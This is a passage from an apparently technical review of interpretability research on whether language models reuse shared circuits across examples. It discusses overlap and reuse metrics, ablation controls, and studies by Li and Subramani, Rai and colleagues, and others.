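If a model has one shared internal structure, most rows of the matrix should look alike. If it has many local mechanisms, the matrix should break into blocks, each with its own examples and components. People who think coherence depends on the domain and the training expect nearly every example to use a core set of components, along with other components that vary from case to case, and they expect this core to be larger in some domains than in others.

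But a single map can also produce a fringe. In the map model of the town with six intersections, the components are the search procedure and each street. The trip from A to F uses the search procedure and the streets A–B, B–E and E–F. The trip from C to D uses the search procedure and the streets C–B, B–E and E–D. These two rows use six components between them and share only two, even though the model is completely coherent. The search procedure appears in all thirty rows, and the street B–E in fourteen. In the route model, each of the thirty rows uses a single component that no other row uses.

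So overlap has to be judged against the structure of the domain. Two cars at E on the way to F are in the same state, so the rows for their next moves should match, whichever way the cars came. Trips that use the same street should share that street's component. A map should produce a fringe that follows the streets in this way. If the fringe depended on whether the question said "go to F" or "drive to F", that would be evidence against coherence.

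### Overlap, consensus and reuse

To measure overlap, researchers usually turn each row into a circuit by keeping the highest-scoring components. Li and Subramani kept the top $K$% for each example and repeated the analysis with $K$ between 1 and 30. The simplest comparison of two circuits $C_i$ and $C_j$ is the Jaccard overlap, the number of components they have in common divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

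$$J(C_i, C_j) = \frac{|C_i \cap C_j|}{|C_i \cup C_j|}$$

The Jaccard similarity of two circuits is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share no components. Chance alone produces some overlap. If each circuit were a random 10% of the components, the expected similarity would be about 0.1/1.9, or 0.05, and with 30% it would be about 0.18.

Tied scores can greatly inflate the overlap between two models' highest-scoring heads. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compares the top ten attention heads of a dense model with those of a version in which three quarters of the weights are zero. Many heads had exactly the same score. The overlap was 0.666 when the program broke ties by a fixed rule, but about 0.028 when it broke them at random. A fixed rule, such as taking the head with the lowest number, picks the same tied heads in both models regardless of the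 models' mechanisms.

Li and Subramani also compare each circuit with a consensus circuit for the whole task. At a threshold $P$, the consensus circuit $S_P$ contains every component that appears in at least that share of the individual circuits. Reuse is the average share of an individual circuit that belongs to it. For $n$ examples:

$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

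Whether high reuse is evidence of one mechanism depends on the threshold, as two small sets of examples show. In the split set, inputs a and b both use components {1,2}, while c and d both use {3,4}. In the core set, inputs a, b and c use {1,2}, and d uses {1,3}.

| | Split set | Core set |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus circuit at 50% | {1,2,3,4} | {1,2} |
| Reuse at 50% | 1.0 | 0.875 |
| Consensus circuit at 75% | empty | {1,2} |
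| Reuse at 75% | 0 | 0.875 |
| Consensus circuit at 100% | empty | {1} |
| Reuse at 100% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average overlap between two inputs | 0.33 | 0.67 |

With a 50% threshold, the split set gets a perfect score even though its two halves share no components. Each component appears in exactly half of the circuits, so the consensus circuit includes all four and therefore contains every input's circuit. The core set averages only 0.875 (three inputs score 1 and one scores 0.5), even though component 1 appears in every input's circuit.

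Raising the threshold to 75% exposes the split set, since no component is that common. Comparing the inputs in pairs is more informative:

| Split set | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two blocks are obvious here. In the core set, every pair overlaps. The overlap is 1 between any two of a, b and c, and one third between d and each of the others. The consensus circuit in the split set has four components, while no input uses more than two, which is also a warning sign.

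Li and Subramani report reuse at a 50% threshold in their main text because reuse at higher thresholds is close to zero for most of their circuits of neurons. They also publish results for other thresholds, up to 100%. Each of their circuits covers a single task, which is less likely than a mixed dataset to split evenly into unrelated halves. But a task that looks uniform to people may still contain two kinds of case for the model, and reuse at 50% would not distinguish an even split from perfect agreement.

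### Shared directions

Cutting each row down to its top components discards the size of the scores. An alternative is to look for patterns in the full matrix $A$ with singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum:

$$A = \sum_r \sigma_r\, u_r v_r^{\top}$$

Each $v_r$ is a pattern of components, $u_r$ measures how strongly each example uses the pattern, and the square of $\sigma_r$ measures how much of the matrix the pattern accounts for. If we enter a 1 for each component an input uses and a 0 for the rest, the split set gives two patterns that account for 50% each, while the core set gives one pattern that accounts for 83%.

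Principal component analysis, a common variant, gives a misleading answer because it subtracts the average row, where a shared mechanism shows up, before looking for patterns. After the subtraction, a single pattern accounts for 100% of what remains in each set. In the split set, that pattern is the contrast between {1,2} and {3,4}, so here it reflects two unrelated mechanisms. A researcher looking for a common core should examine the average row as well as the variation around it.

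If the model is very confident on a few examples, the large scores in their rows may dominate the decomposition, so it helps to rescale each row to the same length. Researchers also have to decide how to handle negative scores. *Induction Meets Biology* ranks components by the absolute value of their scores, which treats a component that supports the right answer like one that works against it. This makes sense for finding important components, but it can hide a real difference between examples when researchers compare mechanisms.

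### Checking a group by ablation

A group of similar rows is only a hypothesis about the network. To test it, researchers switch off the components that the group has in common and measure the accuracy again. Switching off any large part of a network does damage, so Li and Subramani compare the result with a control in which they ablate a random set of other components, with the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks:

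$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy after control} - \text{accuracy after ablating the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

If a model gets 90% right when intact, 75% after the control and 30% without the circuit, the necessity is (75 − 30)/90, or 0.5.

High necessity doesn't show that the components belong to only one group, because some parts of a network are needed for almost everything. So the researchers also ablate each task's circuit and measure the damage to the other tasks. For the split set, ablating {1,2} should break a and b and leave c and d intact. If all four broke, either components 1 and 2 would be among the parts needed for almost everything, or c and d would depend on them in a way the scores didn't show.

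The opposite test measures a circuit's faithfulness by keeping only the circuit and ablating everything else. Averages can hide problems here too. Arora and colleagues point out that when researchers measure faithfulness by the difference between two answers' scores, it can rise far above 1 on some examples and cancel out values below 1 on others. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.6 on half of the examples and 0.4 on the rest would average a perfect 1. The result can also depend on what counts as "only the circuit". If a circuit consists of particular connections, a lenient test keeps every outgoing connection of the components where those connections start. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can make a circuit look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than a test that keeps only the selected connections.

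They also tested each circuit on the other groups' examples. Two circuits may differ because a network has several equivalent routes and the search happened to keep a different one each time. In that case each circuit should work almost as well on the other group's examples, as theirs did for common and rare words. To put a number on this, they start with the connections that all groups have in common, add those that only one group has, and compare the gains in accuracy:

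$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other groups}}{\text{gain on the group itself}}$$

If the added connections raise accuracy by 20 points on their own group and by 5 on the others, the efficiency is 5/20, or 0.25, which suggests that the mechanism mostly helps one group. A value near 1 means the connections help all groups about equally. Without this step, researchers could mistake blocks in the matrix for separate mechanisms.

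### A line that the analysis drew itself

A clinical study shows how processing the attributions can create order. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) trained ModernBERT, a language model suited to classifying text, to tell healthy people from people with cognitive impairment. They turned clinical records into sentences such as "The patient's sex is: male", and the model classified 72% of cases correctly. They wanted explanations that doctors could rely on, but the usual attribution methods often disagree, and small changes to the input can change their scores considerably.

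They applied six attribution methods, including ablation and integrated gradients, to the model's last layer and took a weighted average of the scores. Then they trained a second network to produce explanations that were close to this average, stable, and concentrated on few features. In one version, a sparse autoencoder first converted the activations into features that ideally each have a single meaning.

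Another version added a constraint on the shape of the results. For each feature, the researchers took the scores of all the patients and projected them into two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar cases close together. This gives patient $i$ the coordinates $u_{i1}$ and $u_{i2}$. Training then included the penalty

$$\lambda_5 \sum_i (u_{i1} - u_{i2})^2$$

where $\lambda_5$ sets its strength. The penalty is zero when the two coordinates are equal for every patient, so that all the points lie on one diagonal line. Afterwards, a principal component analysis of the explanations showed an approximately linear structure.

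That result confirms that the penalty worked, but it is not evidence that ModernBERT arranges patients along a line. The same penalty would push the explanations of any classifier towards a line, including a classifier with random weights. Even the split set could satisfy the penalty perfectly, with a and b at (0.1, 0.1) and c and d at (0.9, 0.9). The projection may also contribute, because each patient has only one score per feature, and a method that keeps neighbours together tends to lay single numbers out along a curve even without a penalty.

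Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint imposes a linear structure, and they use it to make the patterns more uniform across patients. They claim that their explanations are more stable and more useful to clinicians. To measure stability, they change the input slightly and record the largest relative change in the explanation. The table gives their results for the impaired group. Lower instability is better, and higher sparseness means that the explanation relies on fewer features.

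| Explanation | Sparseness | Instability relative to input | Instability relative to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six methods combined | 0.42 | 5.05 | 16.35 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.27 | 1.62 | 12.93 |
| With sparse autoencoder and line penalty | 0.40 | 5.44 | 16.30 |

The sparse autoencoder made the explanations much more stable. The gain held up on records from a separate Latin American dataset, on which the researchers had not trained the second network: there, the instability relative to the input was 0.68 for people with Alzheimer's disease. The line penalty restored most of the sparseness but gave up nearly all of the gain in stability. The paper calls this a "modest stability cost", which is hard to square with its own figures. (As printed, the training formula would also reward unstable explanations, presumably because of a slip in the notation.)

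Stability isn't evidence about the classifier either. An explanation method that gave every patient the same scores would be perfectly stable, and it would make every row of an attribution matrix identical. The requirement to stay close to the average of the six methods prevents this extreme case, but a network trained to produce smooth explanations may still smooth away real differences between patients. Averaging the six methods also hides their disagreements, which are useful for judging whether a pattern is real.

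Another experiment raises the Clever Hans problem again. Mamalakis and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5.1 the most influential parts of each text and asked it to assess them. Without the sparse autoencoder, the explanations pointed to artefacts of the task, such as patterns that resembled labels. With it, they pointed to cognitive tests and demographic risk factors. The researchers count this as an improvement, and for a doctor's purposes it may be one. But if the classifier relied on the artefacts, the explanation that revealed them was more accurate. Lapuschkin and colleagues began clustering heatmaps to find such shortcuts.

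### Controls

Researchers can catch many of these errors by running the same analysis on a case where they already know the answer. The easiest control is an untrained network with the same design. It has learned nothing, so any overlap between its rows must come from the architecture, the inputs or the method. For example, some components may score highly on every example because of their position in the network. Overlap in the trained model is interesting only where it exceeds the overlap in the untrained one, which may be well above what random sets of components would give.

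Shuffling the labels can test whether the groups arose by chance. If examples of the same kind overlap more than examples of different kinds, a researcher can reassign the kinds at random many times and count how often the difference is at least as large. Four inputs can form two pairs in only three ways, so even the perfect blocks of the split set would arise by chance one time in three. Twenty inputs can form two groups of ten in 92,378 ways. A more demanding test is to train a second network on shuffled answers, which it can only memorise. If one shared mechanism seems to appear in that network too, the method isn't measuring what it should.

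These controls guard against seeing structure that isn't there. To check that the method can detect two mechanisms when they exist, researchers need a known mixture of two tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on prompts with one of two cues. After one cue, the model had to copy the word that had followed a given word earlier in the prompt, and after the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of the trained models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the full analysis found differences in both structure and function. Copying and remembering are very different tasks, so this doesn't guarantee that the method would detect two similar mechanisms. For their main experiment, the researchers estimate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own group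 of words if that advantage was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

Noise between repetitions must be measured separately. *Induction Meets Biology* repeats the whole search five times on different samples of the data. If two circuits from different repetitions overlap by only 0.4 for the same kind of example, an overlap of 0.4 between different kinds is not evidence of separate mechanisms.

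The attributions should then be checked with a second method, preferably one that fails in different ways. If the first method uses gradients, exact patching on a small sample is a better check than another gradient method, because both gradient methods may miss a component whose effect has levelled off. The two methods can disagree considerably about which components matter, but a claim about coherence only needs the same groups of examples to appear under both methods and to respond in the same way to ablation.

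Finally, researchers should measure structure before any projection, averaging or smoothing. Overlap between the original rows and the eigenvalues of the full similarity matrix don't depend on how a plotting method arranges points. If two groups appear in a UMAP plot but not in the original scores, UMAP may have created them. If training included a penalty for some shape, as in the clinical study, researchers can look for that shape only in attributions from before that training.

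## Do different examples use the same circuits?

Li and Subramani compared the circuits of 1,000 examples for each of six tasks, in five language models with up to four billion weights. Five of the tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and not false", looking up an object's colour in a passage, answering easy science questions, and answering hard ones. The sixth was completing a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the correct name, "Mary".

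Reuse depended almost entirely on what counted as a component. With attention heads and whole MLP blocks, median reuse was 88.6%, so most of a typical example's circuit also belonged to the consensus circuit for its task. With single neurons, median reuse was 3.9%. Both figures come from integrated gradients, with the top 10% of components in each circuit and a consensus threshold of 50%. When a component had to appear in all 1,000 circuits, the mean reuse of heads and blocks was still 38.5%. Neuron reuse was effectively zero at a threshold of 85% and was far below the reuse of heads and blocks at every circuit size from 1% to 30%.

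The true reuse figures may be lower than the published ones. In Gemma 2 2B, one example's circuit has about 23,960 neurons and the average consensus circuit has 2,242, which is 9.4% as many. Li and Subramani also report an average neuron reuse of 9.4% for this model. By their definition, the two percentages should match only if every neuron in the consensus circuit appeared in every example's circuit, and very few do. The published figures for the 50% threshold therefore seem to be upper limits, and the real values could be as low as half of them. Correcting for this would not remove the difference between blocks and neurons.

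The high figure for heads and blocks is also weaker evidence of shared circuits than it seems. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads but only 26 MLP blocks. Each block's score reflects the combined effect of 9,216 neurons, so blocks tend to outrank heads on any input. The top 10% contains 24 components, of which an average of 20 to 24 are MLP blocks, depending on the task. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, so reuse in this model could hardly have been low.

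Examples can also share a large component but use separate mechanisms within it. Suppose the route model of the six-intersection town stored all thirty routes in one MLP block. Every trip's circuit would contain that block, so reuse would be 100%, even though each trip used a different stored route.

### Components that every task needs

If the components that recur across examples of addition carry out addition, ablating them should hurt addition more than ablating another task's circuit does. Li and Subramani tested this with a specificity gap. Write $\Delta_A^B$ for the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after they ablate the consensus circuit of task $B$. With six tasks,

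$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

If removing the addition circuit lowers a model's addition score by 60 points, and removing each of the other five circuits separately lowers it by 58 points on average, the gap is 2 points.

For circuits of heads and blocks, the average gap was 0.7 points. For example, ablating the circuit for science questions damaged addition about as much as ablating the circuit for addition. For circuits of neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. So the components that recur across examples mostly aren't task-specific, and few of the task-specific neurons recur.

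The choice of component also explains part of this. The consensus circuits in Gemma 2 2B contain 19 to 24 of its 26 MLP blocks, and a model that loses that many blocks will fail at almost any task. Too few blocks remain outside the circuit to build a random control with the same make-up, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from losing those particular blocks. When the circuits included only the top 1%, the addition circuit was specific in most of the models.

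Addition also stood out when the researchers ablated only the components that were in one task's circuit and not in another's. Removing the components exclusive to addition reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components reduced accuracy on the other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, 14 of them MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, as heads often do when they contribute little. Another attends to whatever the task is about, directing 34% of its attention to the digits in addition, 47% to "true" and "false" in logic, and 47% to the names in the name task.

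A head like this isn't specific to any task, but it may be what a coherent model would have, like the search procedure that the map model of the town uses for every trip. Li and Subramani suggest that shared components may be reusable operations that help a model generalise. They can't tell from their ablations whether a component is such an operation or only keeps the network running, and they haven't yet worked out what the 14 MLP blocks do.

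### A second scoring method

Li and Subramani repeated the whole analysis with relevance patching. This method also multiplies a difference in activity by a gradient, but it uses modified rules to compute the gradient. For example, it treats the attention pattern as fixed.

| Components | Scoring method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
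| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The contrast between blocks and neurons appears with both methods, but the two methods find very different circuits. For the same task in the same model, their circuits of heads and blocks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23. With integrated gradients alone, the circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

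Differences between the methods explain some of this disagreement. In the two Gemma models, the circuits found by integrated gradients were almost entirely MLP blocks (93.5% and 98.5%), which raises the overlap between tasks. In the same models, attention heads made up 38% to 81% of the circuits found by relevance patching. The methods also measure slightly different things. Relevance patching estimated the effect of restoring a component in the counterfactual run, while integrated gradients average over the path between the two runs. For example, two heads that do the same job may score differently under the two methods.

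The finding that blocks recur and neurons don't is therefore on firmer ground than any list of the components in a circuit.

### Reuse during training

Li and Subramani also tracked reuse during the training of OLMo-2-1B, a 1.2-billion-weight model trained on about four trillion tokens. They used heads and blocks as components and a strict consensus threshold of 95%. Reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. Most of the decline came between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training phase, reuse was 7% to 19% for addition and 19% to 26% for the name task.

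For most of this period, OLMo-2-1B could barely do several of the tasks. A model that can't yet add may process every sum alike because it makes the same crude guess for all of them. In that case, its high circuit reuse comes from not having learned addition. This may explain why the result is the opposite of what one would expect if training gradually replaced many special cases with one mechanism, as it did in the small network that learned modular addition.

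In the final phase, when the developers switched to selected data, accuracy on the colour task rose from 38% to 98% and reuse rose to between 30% and 33%. This fits the idea that the model developed a common mechanism as it learned the task. But reuse on the name task fell to 7% in the same phase. One small model and six tasks are not enough evidence to decide which pattern is typical.

### A faithful circuit with two mechanisms in it

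Researchers usually look for one circuit per dataset and accept it if it is faithful. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when the dataset needs two. They combined equal numbers of additions and entity-binding prompts. An entity-binding prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks for the contents of one box. Their components were the connections between heads and blocks, and each circuit consisted of the top 5% of connections. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

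| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A negative score means that the circuit did worse than a model with everything ablated. Each task's circuit is useless on the other task, so the model evidently handles the two tasks differently. Yet the circuit from the mixture is as faithful on each task as that task's own circuit, so someone who saw only its scores might conclude that one mechanism serves the whole dataset.

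The search had put parts of both mechanisms into the mixed circuit. Of its connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% were only in the one for addition, 55% were only in the one for entity binding, and 2% were in neither. Rai and colleagues found the same with other pairs of tasks, models and scoring methods, where 88% to 99% of the mixed circuit came from the separate ones.

These figures also show that more than half of the addition circuit's connections were unnecessary, at least as measured by faithfulness. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit includes only 43% of the addition circuit's connections, but it is just as faithful on addition. A 5% circuit can have room for several mechanisms, and its faithfulness is weak evidence of how many it contains.

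### Variants of one task

Rai and colleagues next asked whether a model handles variants of a single task in the same way, which is a harder case than two different tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the number of people or objects, the grammar, or the subject matter. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit, then tested that circuit on the other variants. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if its faithfulness on another variant was lower than that of the variant's own circuit by more than the expected noise. The table gives counts of variant pairs across three models. In the sequence completion task, the model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt.

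| Task | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits transferred both ways in fewer than a third of the 136 pairs, but 101 of those pairs came from entity binding, so the overall result mostly reflects that task. In sequence completion, every circuit transferred, which suggests that a single mechanism handled all the variants the researchers tried.

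The one-way transfers are hard to interpret. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two failed on three. We would expect this if one mechanism handles both and the longer sum needs an extra step. Similarly, in the town, a circuit found on trips along the northern streets would fail on trips that also use the southern ones, even if the model used the same map for every trip. Rai and colleagues accept that one mechanism may include the other, or that two different mechanisms may partly overlap.

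The circuit depended heavily on the object's position in the list. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for finding the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts about the first object but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth, although the two tasks are equivalent to a person. The change was gradual, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.60 to 0.76 between the circuits for neighbouring positions and 0.41 between those for the first and the eighth. This looks more like a mixture of mechanisms whose proportions shift along the list than like two separate mechanisms. That would be consistent with earlier research, cited by Rai and colleagues, that found three interacting mechanisms in entity binding.

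The seven pairs that failed to transfer either way are the best evidence of separate mechanisms within one task. Even in those pairs, the median overlap was 0.45, meaning the two circuits shared about 62% of their connections. Pairs that transferred both ways had a median overlap of 0.54, or about 70% shared. So a fairly small difference in connections can separate a circuit that works from one that doesn't.

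### Sorting the examples first

In most datasets, nobody knows beforehand which examples to group together. Rai and colleagues therefore propose grouping examples by their attributions and then finding a circuit for each group. For each example, they score every connection and keep the smallest set that accounts for 99% of the total attribution. They record kept connections as ones and the rest as zeros, which gives a row of up to about a million digits, and compress the row to 20 numbers with principal component analysis. They then use k-means, a standard clustering method, to group examples with similar numbers.

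When the examples came from two tasks, the groups separated the tasks perfectly in all three models. GPT-2's examples formed seven groups, four with only the name task and three with only sequence completion. Each group's circuit was faithful on its own task and close to useless on nearly all examples of the other. As a control, the researchers split the same examples at random, and the resulting circuits worked about equally well on both tasks.

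Within a single task, the method worked best on the seven pairs of variants with the clearest differences, those that did not transfer in either direction. For these pairs, all of the name-task examples and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding examples fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with the 50% that random assignment would give. In four of the seven pairs, the groups' circuits also split cleanly, with each covering a different variant. A fifth pair showed a weaker split, while random groups showed a boundary in two of the seven. For pairs that transferred in one or both directions, the groups were not consistently more structured than random ones.

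Rai and colleagues call their groups hypotheses about mechanisms, and their results support that caution. Two examples can have different attributions because they are worded differently, even when the model uses the same mechanism for both. Two of GPT-2's groups contained name-task prompts with letters in place of names, but only one of those groups had a circuit that worked best on such prompts. The clustering method also returns as many groups as the user requests. For variants of one task, Rai and colleagues set that number to the known number of variants, because an automatic criterion split the examples too finely. A researcher with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know the right number.

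### One mechanism across many neurons

Different examples of addition can share few neurons even if the model always uses the same mechanism, because when a neuron serves several features, its activity also depends on what else is in the input. If low neuron reuse did mean separate mechanisms, the model would have almost a different way of adding for each example, which would be an extreme form of the heuristics account.

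Take four neurons that matter equally for the output. A mechanism common to all examples adds 2 to each of them, and the particular content of an example adds or subtracts 1:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common mechanism | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |
| First example | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Second example | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 and 4 |

The two examples share none of their top neurons, even though the common mechanism contributes most of the activity in both. Comparing top neurons can therefore miss a shared mechanism. It can also suggest one that doesn't exist, because a neuron with several functions can appear in two circuits for unrelated reasons.

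Sparse autoencoders might avoid both mistakes, since each of their features ideally has one meaning. If shared mechanisms were just hard to see among the neurons, we should find more reuse when the components are features instead of neurons. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B, the only one of their five models for which they used autoencoders. This table gives the gaps as percentages of the intact model's accuracy.

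| Components in Gemma 2 2B | Number in the model | Reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 234 | 91–100% on every task | −0.2% |
| Features | 425,984 | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |
| Neurons | 239,616 | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |

Feature reuse was much closer to neuron reuse than to block reuse. Most of the small gain over neurons came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. For the science questions and logical expressions, feature reuse was only 2% to 5%. So for addition, at least, much of the apparent variety among neurons seems to hide shared features, which agrees with the evidence that models share one code for numbers.

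Flaws in the autoencoders could explain the low reuse. They left between 6% and 53% of the variation in the activations unexplained, depending on the layer, and a mechanism in the unexplained part would go unnoticed. Autoencoders can also split one concept into several narrower features, which would lower reuse. The researchers tested for splitting by using autoencoders four times as large on three tasks. Reuse stayed the same for the colour and name tasks and fell slightly for addition, so splitting doesn't seem to be the main cause.

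In the name task, ablating all 256 features in the consensus circuit left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features made the correct name far less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that identify the name differ from example to example.

Those features ought to differ, because even a model with one general procedure for the name task would need different features to represent "Mary" in one sentence and "John" in another. A science question about magnets and one about frogs should have even less in common. Low reuse of features is therefore compatible with either one mechanism that works on varying content or many separate mechanisms. Researchers have to test what the components do to determine which the model uses.

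Measuring how much two circuits overlap is a poor substitute for testing whether one can do the other's task. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) describes circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five concerned its use, such as tracking objects or recalling capitals. The median overlap in connections between the circuits for two tasks was only 0.11, and it was barely higher (0.15) when both tasks were about form. But circuits for tasks about form did better on other tasks about form than on tasks about use, so circuits with few connections in common can partly do each other's tasks. Some of the circuits that Rai and colleagues compared couldn't, even though they shared most of their connections.

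### Exchanging parts between examples

A direct test is to take part of the model's computation on one example, insert it into the computation on another, and see whether it does the same job there. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features to approximate the model's MLP blocks, using features in place of neurons. They then used these features to draw attribution graphs, which trace how features activate one another as the model produces an answer.

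Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas", the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. A similar prompt about Oakland gave a similar graph, with California in place of Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the first prompt and activated the California features from the second, the model answered "Sacramento".

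The two prompts use different features for the state, so a count of shared features would register a difference. But swapping those features shows that the rest of the circuit works with either one. Places that aren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention, which suggests that the circuit works better for some content than for others. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, so the model uses more than one mechanism even on this prompt.

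The study reports that the model's computations often generalise across very different contexts. But the researchers' graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. A simple mechanism that works in many contexts is probably easier to recognise in a graph than a collection of special cases. The study therefore shows that shared mechanisms exist in a large commercial model, but not how much of a dataset they cover.

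In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring that. They used attribution graphs to trace which features of Gemma 2 2B raise a probe's score for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning or truthfulness. The graphs varied from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted a probe's score appeared in the graphs of 100 prompts 6 to 21 times more often than a random feature did.

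The comparison is biased toward that conclusion, because a feature can only predict scores across many prompts if it is active in a fair number of them. The best predictors were therefore bound to be more common than random features. The shared features may also reflect only superficial similarities. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was about equally active for positive and negative texts, so it seems to detect the kind of text rather than its sentiment.

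The core also relates to the probe's score, not the model's answer. When Palit and colleagues ablated the features that appeared only in the graphs for the toxicity probe, the probe's score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the model's next word never changed. When they ablated the features that appeared only in the graphs for the next word, the word changed every time and the score was still 101.8. So even a genuine core for recognising toxicity would not show that the model uses one common mechanism to decide what to write.

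### The same circuit in two languages

Translations offer a cleaner comparison, because the content stays the same while almost every token changes. In its summary of the work on Claude, Anthropic reports features that English, French and Chinese share. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages. They also found very similar features across languages, but decoding was specific to each language.

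Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced nearly all of the mechanism Gemma 2B uses to choose between singular and plural verbs, such as "has" and "have", in English and Spanish. Activation patching identified the same attention head as the most important in both languages. This head adds a signal to the activations at the end of the text, along a single direction, indicating whether the subject is singular or plural. A neuron in the same layer's MLP block responds to this signal. Positive activity in the neuron favours plural verbs in both languages, and negative activity favours singular ones.

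They then added the direction they had found in English sentences to the head's output in Spanish ones. The model switched from singular to plural Spanish verbs, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. The other likely next words stayed mostly the same, so the change didn't just disrupt the model. This shows that a signal from one language plays the same role in the other, and the evidence doesn't depend on how many neurons the two languages share.

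The Spanish circuit differed from the English one in a later MLP block, which contributed notably more in Spanish and contained neurons specific to languages other than English. In a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, the English direction completely reversed the model's choice in Spanish only for plural subjects. Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested only Gemma models and two fairly similar languages, and the signal they studied, grammatical number, has just two values. A shared mechanism is easier to build for grammatical number than for the rules of inheritance in Spain and England, where a model has to preserve the right differences.

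## What gradients, training examples and shifts in the data show

Circuit studies begin with a task a person has chosen, such as addition or subject-verb agreement. Ordinary text is not labeled by task, and a model's mechanisms may divide it in ways no person would think of. Three other methods start with a large sample of text and look for groups afterwards. They compare the gradients of individual predictions, the responses of the model's parts to small shifts in the data, and the training documents that influenced each answer.

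### Clusters of gradients

If two predictions depend on the same weights in the same way, the gradients of their errors should be similar. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to search for "quanta", the basic units they suspect make up a model's knowledge.

A quantum is an indivisible module that retrieves a fact, carries out an algorithm or provides some other basic skill. On their hypothesis, a model either has a given quantum or lacks it, and larger models learn more quanta, starting with the most useful. Suppose the $k$th most useful quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and every quantum lowers the error by the same amount wherever it applies. A model with the first $n$ quanta then has an average error of roughly

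$$L_n \approx L_\infty + c\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the error that remains once every quantum is in place and $c$ is a constant. This would explain why models improve smoothly with size even if each skill appears suddenly. With the exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured in the Pythia models, doubling the number of quanta removes only about 6% of the avoidable error.

The hypothesis concerns how many cases each quantum covers, so it is compatible with either a coherent or a fragmented understanding. A quantum could be a general procedure for addition that the model uses everywhere, or a rule that works only for sums ending in 64.

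To find quanta, the researchers computed the gradient $g_i$ for each of 10,000 predictions, took the cosine of the angle between every pair, and converted it into a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}, \qquad a_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\arccos c_{ij}}{\pi}$$

They then applied spectral clustering, the method that others had used to group heatmaps.

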